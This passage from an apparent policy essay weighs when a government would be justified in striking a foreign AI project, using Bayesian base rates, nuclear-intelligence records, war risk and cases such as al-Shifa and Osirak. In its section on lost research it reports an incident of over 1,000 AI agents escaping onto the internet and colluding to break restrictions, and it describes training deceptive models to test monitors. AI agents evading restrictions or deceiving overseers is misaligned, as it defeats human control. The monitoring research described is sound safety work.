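| 5% | 32% | 45% | 81% |
| 10% | 50% | 63% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 80% | 95% |

The same alarm can therefore leave the probability of danger below 1 percent or raise it above two thirds. Two governments with the same intelligence could disagree completely about whether to strike, even if both calculate correctly.

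Public statements about the risk from AI do not settle the matter. Biddle reports that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance that AI exterminates humanity at over 10 percent. Suppose a government takes the figure as exactly 10 percent and expects the danger to come from one of 100 projects. If each project is equally likely to cause the catastrophe, independently of the others, the base rate is about 0.1 percent. But all the projects may use similar methods and so be dangerous together or not at all, in which case the base rate is 10 percent. A single alarm would then mean a probability of about 1 percent on one assumption and 50 percent on the other. (If the projects stand or fall together, silence at the other 99 would also be evidence about this one.)

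Analysts also have to choose which group of projects to compare a suspicious one with. A secret military project that lets AI systems design their own successors could be compared with all large AI projects, with secret ones or with those that automate AI research. Dangerous projects are presumably more common in the narrower groups. But analysts who choose a higher base rate because the project is secret would count the secrecy twice if they also treated it as a warning sign.

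When officials cannot agree on a base rate, it helps to work backwards from the threshold for action to the base rate above which a strike would be worthwhile. In the running example, that base rate is 5.3 percent with one alarm and 0.6 percent with two independent alarms. Officials may agree that the true base rate is above or below such a figure even if they cannot name a number. If they cannot agree even on that, the alarm is not enough to decide whether to strike.

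### The record of nuclear intelligence

Past assessments of foreign nuclear programs are the closest thing to a track record for this kind of judgment. Like AI projects, nuclear programs are technically complex, partly secret, and share much of their technology with civilian industry. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on US failures to predict nuclear weapons programs, describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others.

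US forecasts of rival nuclear programs were wrong from the start. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies at the end of the Second World War thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

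Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, compared declassified American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and summarized the results for Good Authority. By his count, American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He found that agencies that erred usually underestimated a program, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The exaggerated American estimates of Iraqi weapons in 2003 were a major exception.

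To calculate the probability of danger after an alarm, a government needs separate accuracy figures for dangerous and harmless projects. An overall accuracy figure, even one above 90 percent, does not give the hit rate. In the example of 100 projects, the warning method is right 90 percent of the time, but most of its alarms are false. An agency that never raised an alarm would be right 98 percent of the time and would miss every dangerous project.

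Despite the frequent underestimates, US agencies also overpredicted how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, in part because they focused on what countries were able to build. An agency may be slow to notice a determined government's progress and still expect too many capable governments to seek weapons. Analysts of AI could easily repeat both mistakes, since a country's computing capacity is easier to observe than its plans for using that capacity.

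Bollfrass also found that agencies judged large, complex nuclear programs less accurately than small ones, and collecting more information did not seem to compensate. They did worse on programs that relied heavily on imports, even though supply chains should be easier to trace. Estimates were better where international inspections of civilian facilities were stricter. A large AI program built on imported chips would therefore be hard to judge, but inspections might help even if they covered only its openly declared sites.

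Intelligence agencies can learn from their mistakes. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, cites that result alongside a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough. AI analysts have had few chances to learn this way because they have no comparable set of past judgments with known outcomes.

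### How far to trust a stated probability

A decision-maker often receives one number or phrase from an official, such as "90 percent" or "almost certain". Friedman's study tested the accuracy of such judgments by asking nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Most of the officials would have scored better by answering 50 percent to every question.

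The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever they were asked about. Friedman gave two groups opposite versions of some questions. One group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110 percent, and exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions.

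Analysts may therefore give a higher probability that a project is a bid for superintelligence if the government asks how likely that is than if it asks how likely the project is to be something else. Friedman recommends making analysts divide the probability among several explanations, which for a new data center might include a commercial cloud service, scientific research, ordinary military work and a bid for superintelligence.

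These results came from quick survey answers, and agencies put much more work into a real assessment. The results also do not give governments a correction to apply to every estimate, because many of the survey's statements were true, while dangerous AI projects may be rare. Raising every official's 10 percent to 32 percent would bring many harmless projects close to the strike threshold. But it seems possible to reduce the bias. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence became more cautious and gave more accurate answers.

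### Reading an AI project from outside

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the most visible signs of AI progress (computing power, chips and data centers) can lead a government into both false alarms and missed threats. In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States then begins sabotaging a project that was never a threat.

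A stockpile of chips is weak evidence of danger because dangerous projects and large harmless ones both need chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of dangerous projects and 60 percent of large harmless ones begin with a stockpile. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and seeing the stockpile raises the probability of danger from 2 percent to 3 percent. Better satellites would make the government more certain that the chips were there but would do little to show what they were for.

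Arnold's example of a missed advance is DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company had spent considerably less than American developers did on leading models and needed much less infrastructure. It credited these savings partly to better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised. Anyone who judged DeepSeek by the size of its data centers would have underrated it. Arnold therefore wants agencies to track new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data, as well as talent and energy.

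DeepSeek-R1 was not a dangerous project of the kind this decision concerns, so the case shows only that a government can miss technical progress. The surprise may also have been due as much to inattention as to secrecy, since DeepSeek had published a technical report on R1's underlying model the month before.

The difficulty gets worse when a developer has something to hide. Arnold points out that a country close to superintelligence would have good reason to spread false information suggesting it was behind. Agencies can test their methods only on projects they know about, most of which have no special reason to deceive them, so the hit rate on a dangerous project could be much lower than those tests suggest. Arnold also notes that the work is spread over many laboratories and sites, and that a sudden breakthrough could make last month's assessment useless.

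Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Rivals would be tempted to attack on poor evidence even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that MAIM would help by encouraging states to verify where chips are and to let AI systems help inspect data centers.

The reply reasonably defends MAIM against the charge that it created the problem. It is less useful to a government that has to judge a particular project today, because that government's alarms are still unreliable even if they would be equally unreliable under other policies. Verification would help, but rivals would have to agree to it first. Hendrycks and Khoja do suggest a stronger warning sign than a stock of chips, namely a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. Presumably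 few harmless projects would do this, so the likelihood ratio should be higher. But from outside, a data center doing this work may look the same as one serving ordinary customers, so agencies would need spies, inspectors or access to the developer's records to detect it.

An agency that flagged every project above a certain amount of computing power could both raise false alarms and miss threats. It might flag an ordinary model because it overestimated the computing power used, and even with an accurate estimate it might ignore a highly capable model that fell below the threshold. Agencies can at least test their estimates on developers willing to reveal the true figures.

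### When the model behind the number may be wrong

Every probability so far has assumed that the analysts' description of the problem is correct. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined what happens when it may not be in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in very small probabilities of disaster, such as those that physicists had calculated for the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also has to allow for the chance that the argument contains a mistake:

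P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts examine an AI project and calculate a one in a million chance that it is dangerous. The government thinks there is a 1 percent chance that their argument is flawed, in which case it would use the base rate of 2 percent. The possibility of a flaw alone adds 1 percent of 2 percent, or one in 5,000, which is 200 times the experts' figure. Almost all of the total probability therefore comes from doubt about the argument, and more precise calculations within the same argument would hardly change it.

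Experts do make such mistakes. Ord and colleagues give the example of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, in which the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons when its designers had expected 4 to 8. They had overlooked reactions in one form of lithium in the fuel, and more care with the rest of the calculation would not have corrected that. Friedman also found that when national security officials declared themselves completely certain of an answer, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

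If a proof of safety turns out to be flawed, the government should return to what it would have believed without the proof. The flaw removes a reason for thinking the project safe, but it does not show that the project is dangerous. In the example, even complete distrust of the experts would only raise the probability back to 2 percent, far below the threshold for a strike. Someone who wants to act because "the experts could be wrong" still has to explain why danger would be likely if they were.

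Doubt about the model can also count against action. Two independent alarms gave a probability of 62 percent in the worked example, but both methods may measure something unrelated to danger. If so, the alarms are uninformative and the probability is still 2 percent. Assuming that the pair of alarms was equally likely to occur whether or not the methods work, the government should average the two figures according to how much it trusts the methods. At 70 percent trust the result is 44 percent, which is high enough to justify a strike. At 50 percent trust it is 32 percent, which is just too low. The government would need to be at least 52 percent confident that its methods detect danger, and for superintelligence nobody has yet had a known dangerous project on which to test them.

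## What acting against a harmless project costs

The 33 percent threshold for a strike is based on an assumed cost of 20, a fifth of the loss from an unstopped catastrophe. Most of that cost comes from the risk of war. In the running example, the government thinks a strike has a 20 percent chance of starting a war that would cost 80, which adds 16. Harm to civilians who depend on the data center adds 1, lost research adds 2, and lost credibility for later warnings adds 1.

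Strictly, the last two costs apply only to a false alarm. Few people would miss the research of a project that was about to cause a catastrophe, and a strike that prevented the catastrophe would make the next warning easier to believe. Without those costs, a strike on a dangerous project would cost 17, and the threshold would fall from 33 to 32 percent. The change is small because a strike risks war whether or not the project is dangerous, so the running example uses a cost of 20 in both cases.

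### War and escalation

The table changes only the chance that a strike starts a war.

| Chance of war | Cost of the strike | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 13% |
| 10% | 12 | 20% |
| 20% | 20 | 33% |
| 50% | 44 | 73% |
| 80% | 68 | None |

If the chance of war is above 70 percent, the strike does more expected harm than the 60 it would prevent, so it would not be justified even if the project were certain to be dangerous. Below 70 percent, each extra percentage point in the chance of war raises the probability of danger needed to justify the strike by about 1.3 points. Two officials who agree about the project can therefore disagree about the strike because only one of them expects the other side to back down.

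The figure of 80 for war is an average over wars of very different sizes. A missile exchange that ended within days might rate only 20, and a 20 percent chance of one would put the threshold at 13 percent. If the catastrophe meant human extinction, a war four fifths as bad would have to be enormous. It could be smaller if the government mainly feared another country's dominance.

No government has openly attacked another country's AI project to stop it from becoming dangerous, so there is no track record for estimating the chance of war. Experts disagree even about whether governments would attempt such an attack. In the range of views on how likely an attempt is, Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette of RAND at the low end.

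The most detailed study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They leave aside whether AGI is technically possible and ask what rapid progress toward it would do to international stability. Four variables matter in their analysis:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that a state expects
- how well the available preventive actions would work
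- how much those actions would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or because the rival would make excessive demands once it was stronger

Burdette and Demelash applied these variables to three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. They concluded that war was unlikely, but that a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which need not grow into wars. If the comparison is right, one danger is that a false alarm prompts the leading country to attack a rival that is further behind than it looks.

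In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, the AI policy writer Jack Clark reports on the RAND study, which says the risk of attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because countries that are behind can hope to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI might become could make leaders more willing to attack.

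The table needs the chance of war once a strike has happened, but the low probability in the RAND study is Burdette and Demelash's estimate of how likely states are to go to war over AGI. That probability can be low because a strike would be likely to lead to war, if fear of escalation makes leaders hold back. The same applies to the doubt Rendall and colleagues express about whether China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI, so a government should not take either as evidence that strikes are safe.

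*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) borrows the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and argues that these assumptions undermine the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments are rational and understand this, then rivals should see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk war to stop it. The United States could avoid that risk only if its rivals did not grasp what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. The paper does not defend the assumptions, so someone who doubts that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent can accept its reasoning and still think war unlikely.

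In Katzke and Futerman's account, provoking full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the project succeed. The attacker might therefore choose a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, and count on both sides wanting to avoid anything worse. Katzke and Futerman think the non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely because those options seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation. An attacker who reasons this way is using the first row of the table, which assumes a 5 percent chance of war. If the true chance is 50 percent, the attacker will strike once the probability of danger reaches 13 percent, when it should wait until 73 percent.

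Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to distrust such confidence. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong, so each side may believe it would win a war. One side may enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised its systems. Automated warfare would leave leaders less time to calm a crisis. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of war between China and the United States. A strike on an AI project would add to those tensions.

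Patell and Guest also present a simple mathematical model of the choice between fighting and waiting. The leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage. It has no wish to exploit it now, but there is a probability p that it will turn aggressive later. Its rival can start a war at once, at a cost of c, or wait and lose V if the leading state does turn aggressive. The rival should wait as long as

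p ≤ c/V

This is the threshold C/(eL) with an effectiveness of 1, because war always stops the project in the model. The model also assumes that acting always means war. If a war costs 80 and the loss is 100, the rival should wait unless it is more than 80 percent sure of future aggression. The strike in the running example is only 60 percent effective, so if it were certain to start a war, it would never be worthwhile, because it would cost 84 and save at most 60.

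It is unclear whether the owner of a harmless project would retaliate more or less than the owner of a dangerous one. The owner of a harmless project would lose something less valuable, but would know that the attacker's stated reason was false and might suspect a pretext for a wider war. China, a nuclear power, did not respond with force when American aircraft mistakenly bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said that it had meant to hit a Yugoslav government building, apologized and paid compensation, but China was furious and many Chinese people never believed the explanation. A deliberate strike on Chinese soil would be a much greater provocation, and the United States could not claim to have hit the wrong building.

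### Civilians who depend on the facility

*Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the results of attacks on data centers in two wars in 2026. In March, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to other organizations. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept at two of the facilities and nowhere else. Most customers had been able to resume work in other regions using backups or data they could still copy.

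In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers owned by Yandex, the Russian search and cloud company. People across Russia had trouble sending emails, making payments and getting directions. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centers. President Zelenskyy suggested that the attack had also reduced bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

Neither attacker was trying to stop a dangerous AI project, and both attacks took place in wars that had already begun, so they are weak evidence of how likely a strike is to start a war. They are better evidence of how a strike would harm civilians. Two of the Yandex sites handled both AI work and ordinary cloud services, so an attacker who cared only about the AI would still have interrupted people's emails and payments. Ukraine's retaliation also suggests that a government that strikes a data center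 may lose some of its own data centers, which would harm its citizens too.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states place AI infrastructure far from population centers. This would protect people who would otherwise live near it, but Yandex's customers lost services wherever they lived. To protect customers, operators would have to keep the computers that train advanced AI separate from those that run everyday services, or at least store copies elsewhere.

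Some of the harm reaches people who were never customers. Martin notes that insuring data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive since the attacks, and that a planned AI campus in the Emirates, which Iran had threatened, is reportedly under review. Businesses may abandon harmless projects for fear of a strike, even if no one attacks those projects.

The running example sets civilian harm at 1, which suits a data center that does little except AI research. If the site also handled a country's payments, civilian harm might be 5. That would raise the total harm from the strike to 24 and the threshold to 40 percent.

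### Lost research, including research on safety

A government that acts on a false alarm also delays or prevents the project's discoveries. If its researchers were designing drugs, patients will wait longer for those drugs. If they were working on AI safety, the government may have made a catastrophe elsewhere more likely.

Safety researchers need advanced models for much of their work because some dangerous behavior appears only in capable systems. A weak model cannot recognize when it is being tested, so researchers cannot use it to learn whether a test would catch a model that can. Researchers also deliberately train models to deceive, then check whether their monitoring methods expose the deception. A method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one, so researchers have to try it on both.

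The effect of a halt on this work depends on what the government forbids. A ban on new training runs would let researchers go on studying existing models, perhaps for years, but they could not test their methods on the next generation. If the government also restricted the use of existing models, most of the research would stop. A missile strike would stop all the work at the site, and nobody could grant an exemption afterwards.

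In the running example, the cost of 2 for lost safety research would be right if that research would have cut the chance of a catastrophe at other projects by two percentage points, since 2 percent of 100 is 2. If a project employed some of the best safety researchers and its work would have cut that chance by 10 points, the cost of losing that work would be 10. The total cost of the strike would then be 28, and the threshold would be 47 percent.

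The United States faced a similar problem with virus research. In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily while experts assessed the risks and benefits.

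The pause affected 21 projects. In some of them, researchers were adapting the MERS virus, which does not naturally infect mice, so that they could test drugs and vaccines in mice. The rules allowed exceptions for work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health eventually exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals one by one.

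The ten exemptions suggest that the original pause was too broad. They let some valuable work resume after a delay, but the other 11 projects were not exempted. The ten exempted projects were not necessarily false alarms, because officials could exempt a dangerous project if the country needed it. Adapting a virus to a new host, for example, could be both dangerous and needed.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would halt AI development much more broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

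The proposed superintelligence ban would cover more than its name suggests. The bill's summary defines a system as superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Many people would call that AGI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

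Neither the summary nor the sponsors' earlier announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions an exemption for safety research. The new agency would monitor advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so presumably some people would still study those systems under its authority. But a researcher who trained a model to deceive, to test a monitoring method, might be building a banned system. Developers would have to submit plans to the agency before starting work. Safety projects could perhaps win approval that way, but only once the agency existed. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs.

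Supporters of the bill think it is worth the lost research. Sanders argues that it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their own leaders admit that they are losing control. His office cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Some people whose work a pause might interrupt agree with Sanders. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works in OpenAI's safety division and supports the bill. He says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

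The case for accepting the loss to safety research is fairly good if everyone stops. Safety research is urgent mainly because developers keep building more capable systems, so a worldwide halt would slow the research but also give researchers more time. They could resume their work later, but nobody could undo a catastrophe. One reason to refuse exemptions is that a company could describe almost any experiment on a powerful model as safety research.

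If only one country stops, it gives up much of its safety research while the danger keeps growing abroad. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not any were reached. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause for that reason. The bill is unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti, but any later proposal for a national halt will face the same objection.

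The value of research matters more for a legal order than for a strike. An order against a domestic project carries no risk of war and need not interrupt other services, so in the running example the loss would be only 3, with 2 for research and 1 for credibility. If the order worked as well as the strike, its threshold would be 5 percent. Raising the value of the lost research from 2 to 8 would triple that threshold to 15 percent but raise the strike's threshold by less than a third, to 43 percent. Officials considering a missile strike should therefore spend most of their effort estimating the chance of war, while those drafting a domestic ban need to know what the research is worth.

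### The al-Shifa strike and the next warning

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. Thirteen days later, the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and to the production of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample taken near the factory. The CIA had found EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX, in the sample.

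The evidence looked weaker after the strike. American officials had not known that a businessman named Salah Idris had bought the factory a few months earlier. The United States froze his assets but released them in 1999 after he sued. Scientists working for his lawyers tested samples from the site and found no EMPTA. Sudan asked the United Nations Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request. President Clinton and several of his senior advisers continued to defend the decision, but the 9/11 Commission, which interviewed them, said in its 2004 report that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The strike was probably a false alarm, although nobody has proved it.

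Sudan had no means of fighting the United States, so the risk of war was negligible. Most of the harm came from the lost medicine. The missiles killed a night watchman and injured several other people, but the Al-Shifa factory had produced a large share of Sudan's medicines, including drugs for malaria. Werner Daum, the German ambassador to Sudan at the time, later guessed that its destruction had led to several tens of thousands of deaths. He had no mortality figures to support this, and Sudan could import some of the lost drugs, so the true number may be far lower. A planner who counted only the people inside the factory would have missed most of the possible harm.

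The al-Shifa strike also seems to have made the United States more hesitant. The 9/11 Commission thought the doubtful evidence about al-Shifa probably affected later decisions on using force against bin Laden, as did the failure of the strikes, the partisanship of the time and the accusation that Clinton was trying to distract the public from a scandal. Over the following year, American officials considered and rejected several more chances to attack bin Laden, partly because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing civilians. Their doubts may have been reasonable each time, but bin Laden was a real threat, so a likely false alarm may have contributed to a missed threat.

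A mistake can also make other countries less willing to believe later warnings. In August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, the British House of Commons voted against preparing to join military action. Many members recalled the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons.

Bayes' rule can show how a mistake has this effect. In the earlier example, two independent alarms raised the probability of danger to 62 percent. If a public mistake leads the government's allies to think that each method flags 20 percent of harmless projects instead of 10, the same two alarms will raise their estimate to only 29 percent. The government would still want to strike, but allies with the same 33 percent threshold would refuse to help.

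The cost of such a refusal depends on whether a real threat appears later. A justified strike on a dangerous project saves 60 and costs 20, so losing the chance to carry one out costs 40. If a false alarm today creates a 2.5 percent chance of that loss, the lost credibility costs 1, as in the running example. At a 25 percent chance, it would cost 10, and the threshold for today's strike would rise to 48 percent. A government that expects to need its allies' trust again soon should therefore demand stronger evidence now.

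The allies may also be right to distrust the government's methods. If the methods really do flag 20 percent of harmless projects, the allies' caution prevents bad strikes and the government has lost nothing by it. Lost credibility does harm only when people distrust a method more than they should. A government could reduce that risk by letting its allies examine how the mistake happened. But it also has a reason to hide the mistake, and if it hides it even from its own analysts, they will go on trusting the method too much.

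## How much preventive action achieves when the threat is real

If a government leaves a dangerous project alone and catastrophe follows, its inaction should be faulted only for the loss that action would have prevented. In the running example, the catastrophe causes a loss of 100. The strike would have removed 60 of that loss but caused a loss of 20 itself, so holding back made the expected outcome worse by 40, though critics will blame the government for the whole 100. If the strike would have removed only 10, the government was right not to launch it, even though the project was dangerous.

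### Four possible results

An attack on a dangerous project can end it, delay it, drive it to a hidden site or spur its owner to work faster. Its effectiveness is the average of these results, weighted by their likelihood. The invented numbers below give the effectiveness of 0.6 used in the running example.

| Result | Chance | Share of the loss removed | Contribution to effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
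| Prevention: the owner gives up for good | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Delay: the owner rebuilds and finishes later | 30% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Displacement: the work goes on at a hidden site | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Acceleration: the owner commits more money and takes more risks | 10% | −50% | −0.05 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.60 |

Most of the effectiveness comes from the chance that the owner gives up. If the owner were more determined, the chances might be 10 percent for prevention, 50 percent for delay, and 20 percent each for displacement and acceleration. The effectiveness would then be 0.25, and the action threshold would rise from 33 to 80 percent.

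Effectiveness can also be negative, if acceleration is likely enough to outweigh the strike's other effects. No probability of danger would then justify the strike, and the more certain the government was of the danger, the more reason it would have to hold back.

These figures compare an attack with doing nothing, which may be the wrong comparison. Suppose inspectors would cut the loss from 100 to 30, while a strike would cut it to 40 but lead the owner to expel the inspectors. The loss would then be 10 higher with the strike than with inspections, even if the strike had no other drawbacks.

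### What a delay is worth

A delay removes part of the loss only if people use the time, for example to make AI easier to control or to negotiate an agreement. Suppose they remove 10 percent of the remaining danger each year. A strike that itself causes a loss of 20 would then have to delay the project by more than two years to be worthwhile, even if the project were certain to be dangerous. To be as effective as the strike in the running example, it would have to delay the project by almost nine years, or by a little over two and a half years if people removed 30 percent of the remaining danger each year.

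A government could strike again whenever the owner rebuilt, but each strike would cause further losses. If each strike gained one year and people removed 10 percent of the danger in that year, every strike would cause a loss of 20 to prevent a loss of 10 or less.

The value of a delay also depends on the kind of danger. If a government fears that the leading country will dominate its rivals, a six-month delay could let a rival that is six months behind catch up, which might remove most of the danger. If it fears that humanity will lose control of AI, the same delay helps only through what safety researchers and diplomats achieve during it. The delay may even do harm by putting a less careful developer in the lead. If that developer's AI were 1.5 times as likely to escape control as the original leader's, the effectiveness of the strike would be −0.5.

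### Attacks on nuclear programs

The best evidence about effectiveness comes from attacks on nuclear facilities. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, analyzed 16 such attacks from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks did less, because attackers often missed their targets or did not know where the most important ones were. The attacks that worked came well before the threat was imminent, and international law gives such early attacks the least support. A government that struck an AI project equally early would probably also have weak evidence that the project was dangerous.

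Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and governments did not choose their targets at random. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps used a separate data set, covering 1941 to 2000, that included cases in which a country seriously considered an attack. They found that a government was more likely to attack a country it expected to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Such countries may also be unusually determined to rebuild, in which case the record would understate how well a strike works against a less determined one.

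The record could also be too encouraging. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer notes that attackers have usually targeted countries they suspected of wanting a nuclear option, not countries about to acquire a weapon. She suggests that the results depend on how advanced the program is. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that has mastered producing nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, has already invested a great deal, and may hurry to build a bomb to deter the next attack.

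Braut-Hegghammer offers this as a plausible hypothesis. If it also holds for AI, a strike is least likely to work against the United States or China, which have the most advanced projects and the most expertise to rebuild them.

### The dispute over Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli fighter planes destroyed a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Many politicians came to see the raid as a model of successful prevention. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said it had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years, and Dick Cheney thanked the pilots for making the 1991 Gulf War easier.

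Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear program. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The CIA thought it could produce about 1 kilogram a year and Israel thought 8 kilograms, while even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To divert enough for one bomb, Iraqi workers would have had to move radioactive fuel rods about 1,200 times without alerting French technicians or international inspectors. France could have responded by cutting off the fuel.

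Reiter reports that after the raid, Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein released the country's leading nuclear physicist from prison to work on it. Iraq also stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium. The program therefore shifted toward secret enrichment and sped up after the raid, although some of the growth might have happened anyway because Iraq was at war with Iran.

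Reiter calls Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best one. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, several times most other estimates. He adds that Iraq had not solved other problems of bomb design by 1991, so it would probably have had no weapon by then even without the raid. One of Iraq's leading scientists expected to have enough enriched uranium for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

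Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route but also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Reiter reports that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his account relies partly on a former Iraqi scientist whom others have accused of exaggerating.

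If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel attacked a project that was not yet a weapons program and helped create one. That counts as harm from a false alarm, because effectiveness covers only projects that are already dangerous. In the running example, a 10 percent chance of making a harmless project dangerous would add 10 to the harm of striking a harmless project and raise the threshold from 33 to 43 percent.

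The Gulf War and the inspections that followed finally stopped the Iraqi program. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official whom Reiter quotes, thinks the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for that to happen. If he is right, the delay was very valuable, but only because Iraq invaded Kuwait nine years after the raid, which Israel could not have planned on.

### The strikes on Iran

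In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in a 12-day campaign. Officials soon disagreed about how much the strikes had achieved. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the Israel Atomic Energy Commission said the strikes had set Iran back "by many years", while the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Unnamed officials told CNN that Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact.

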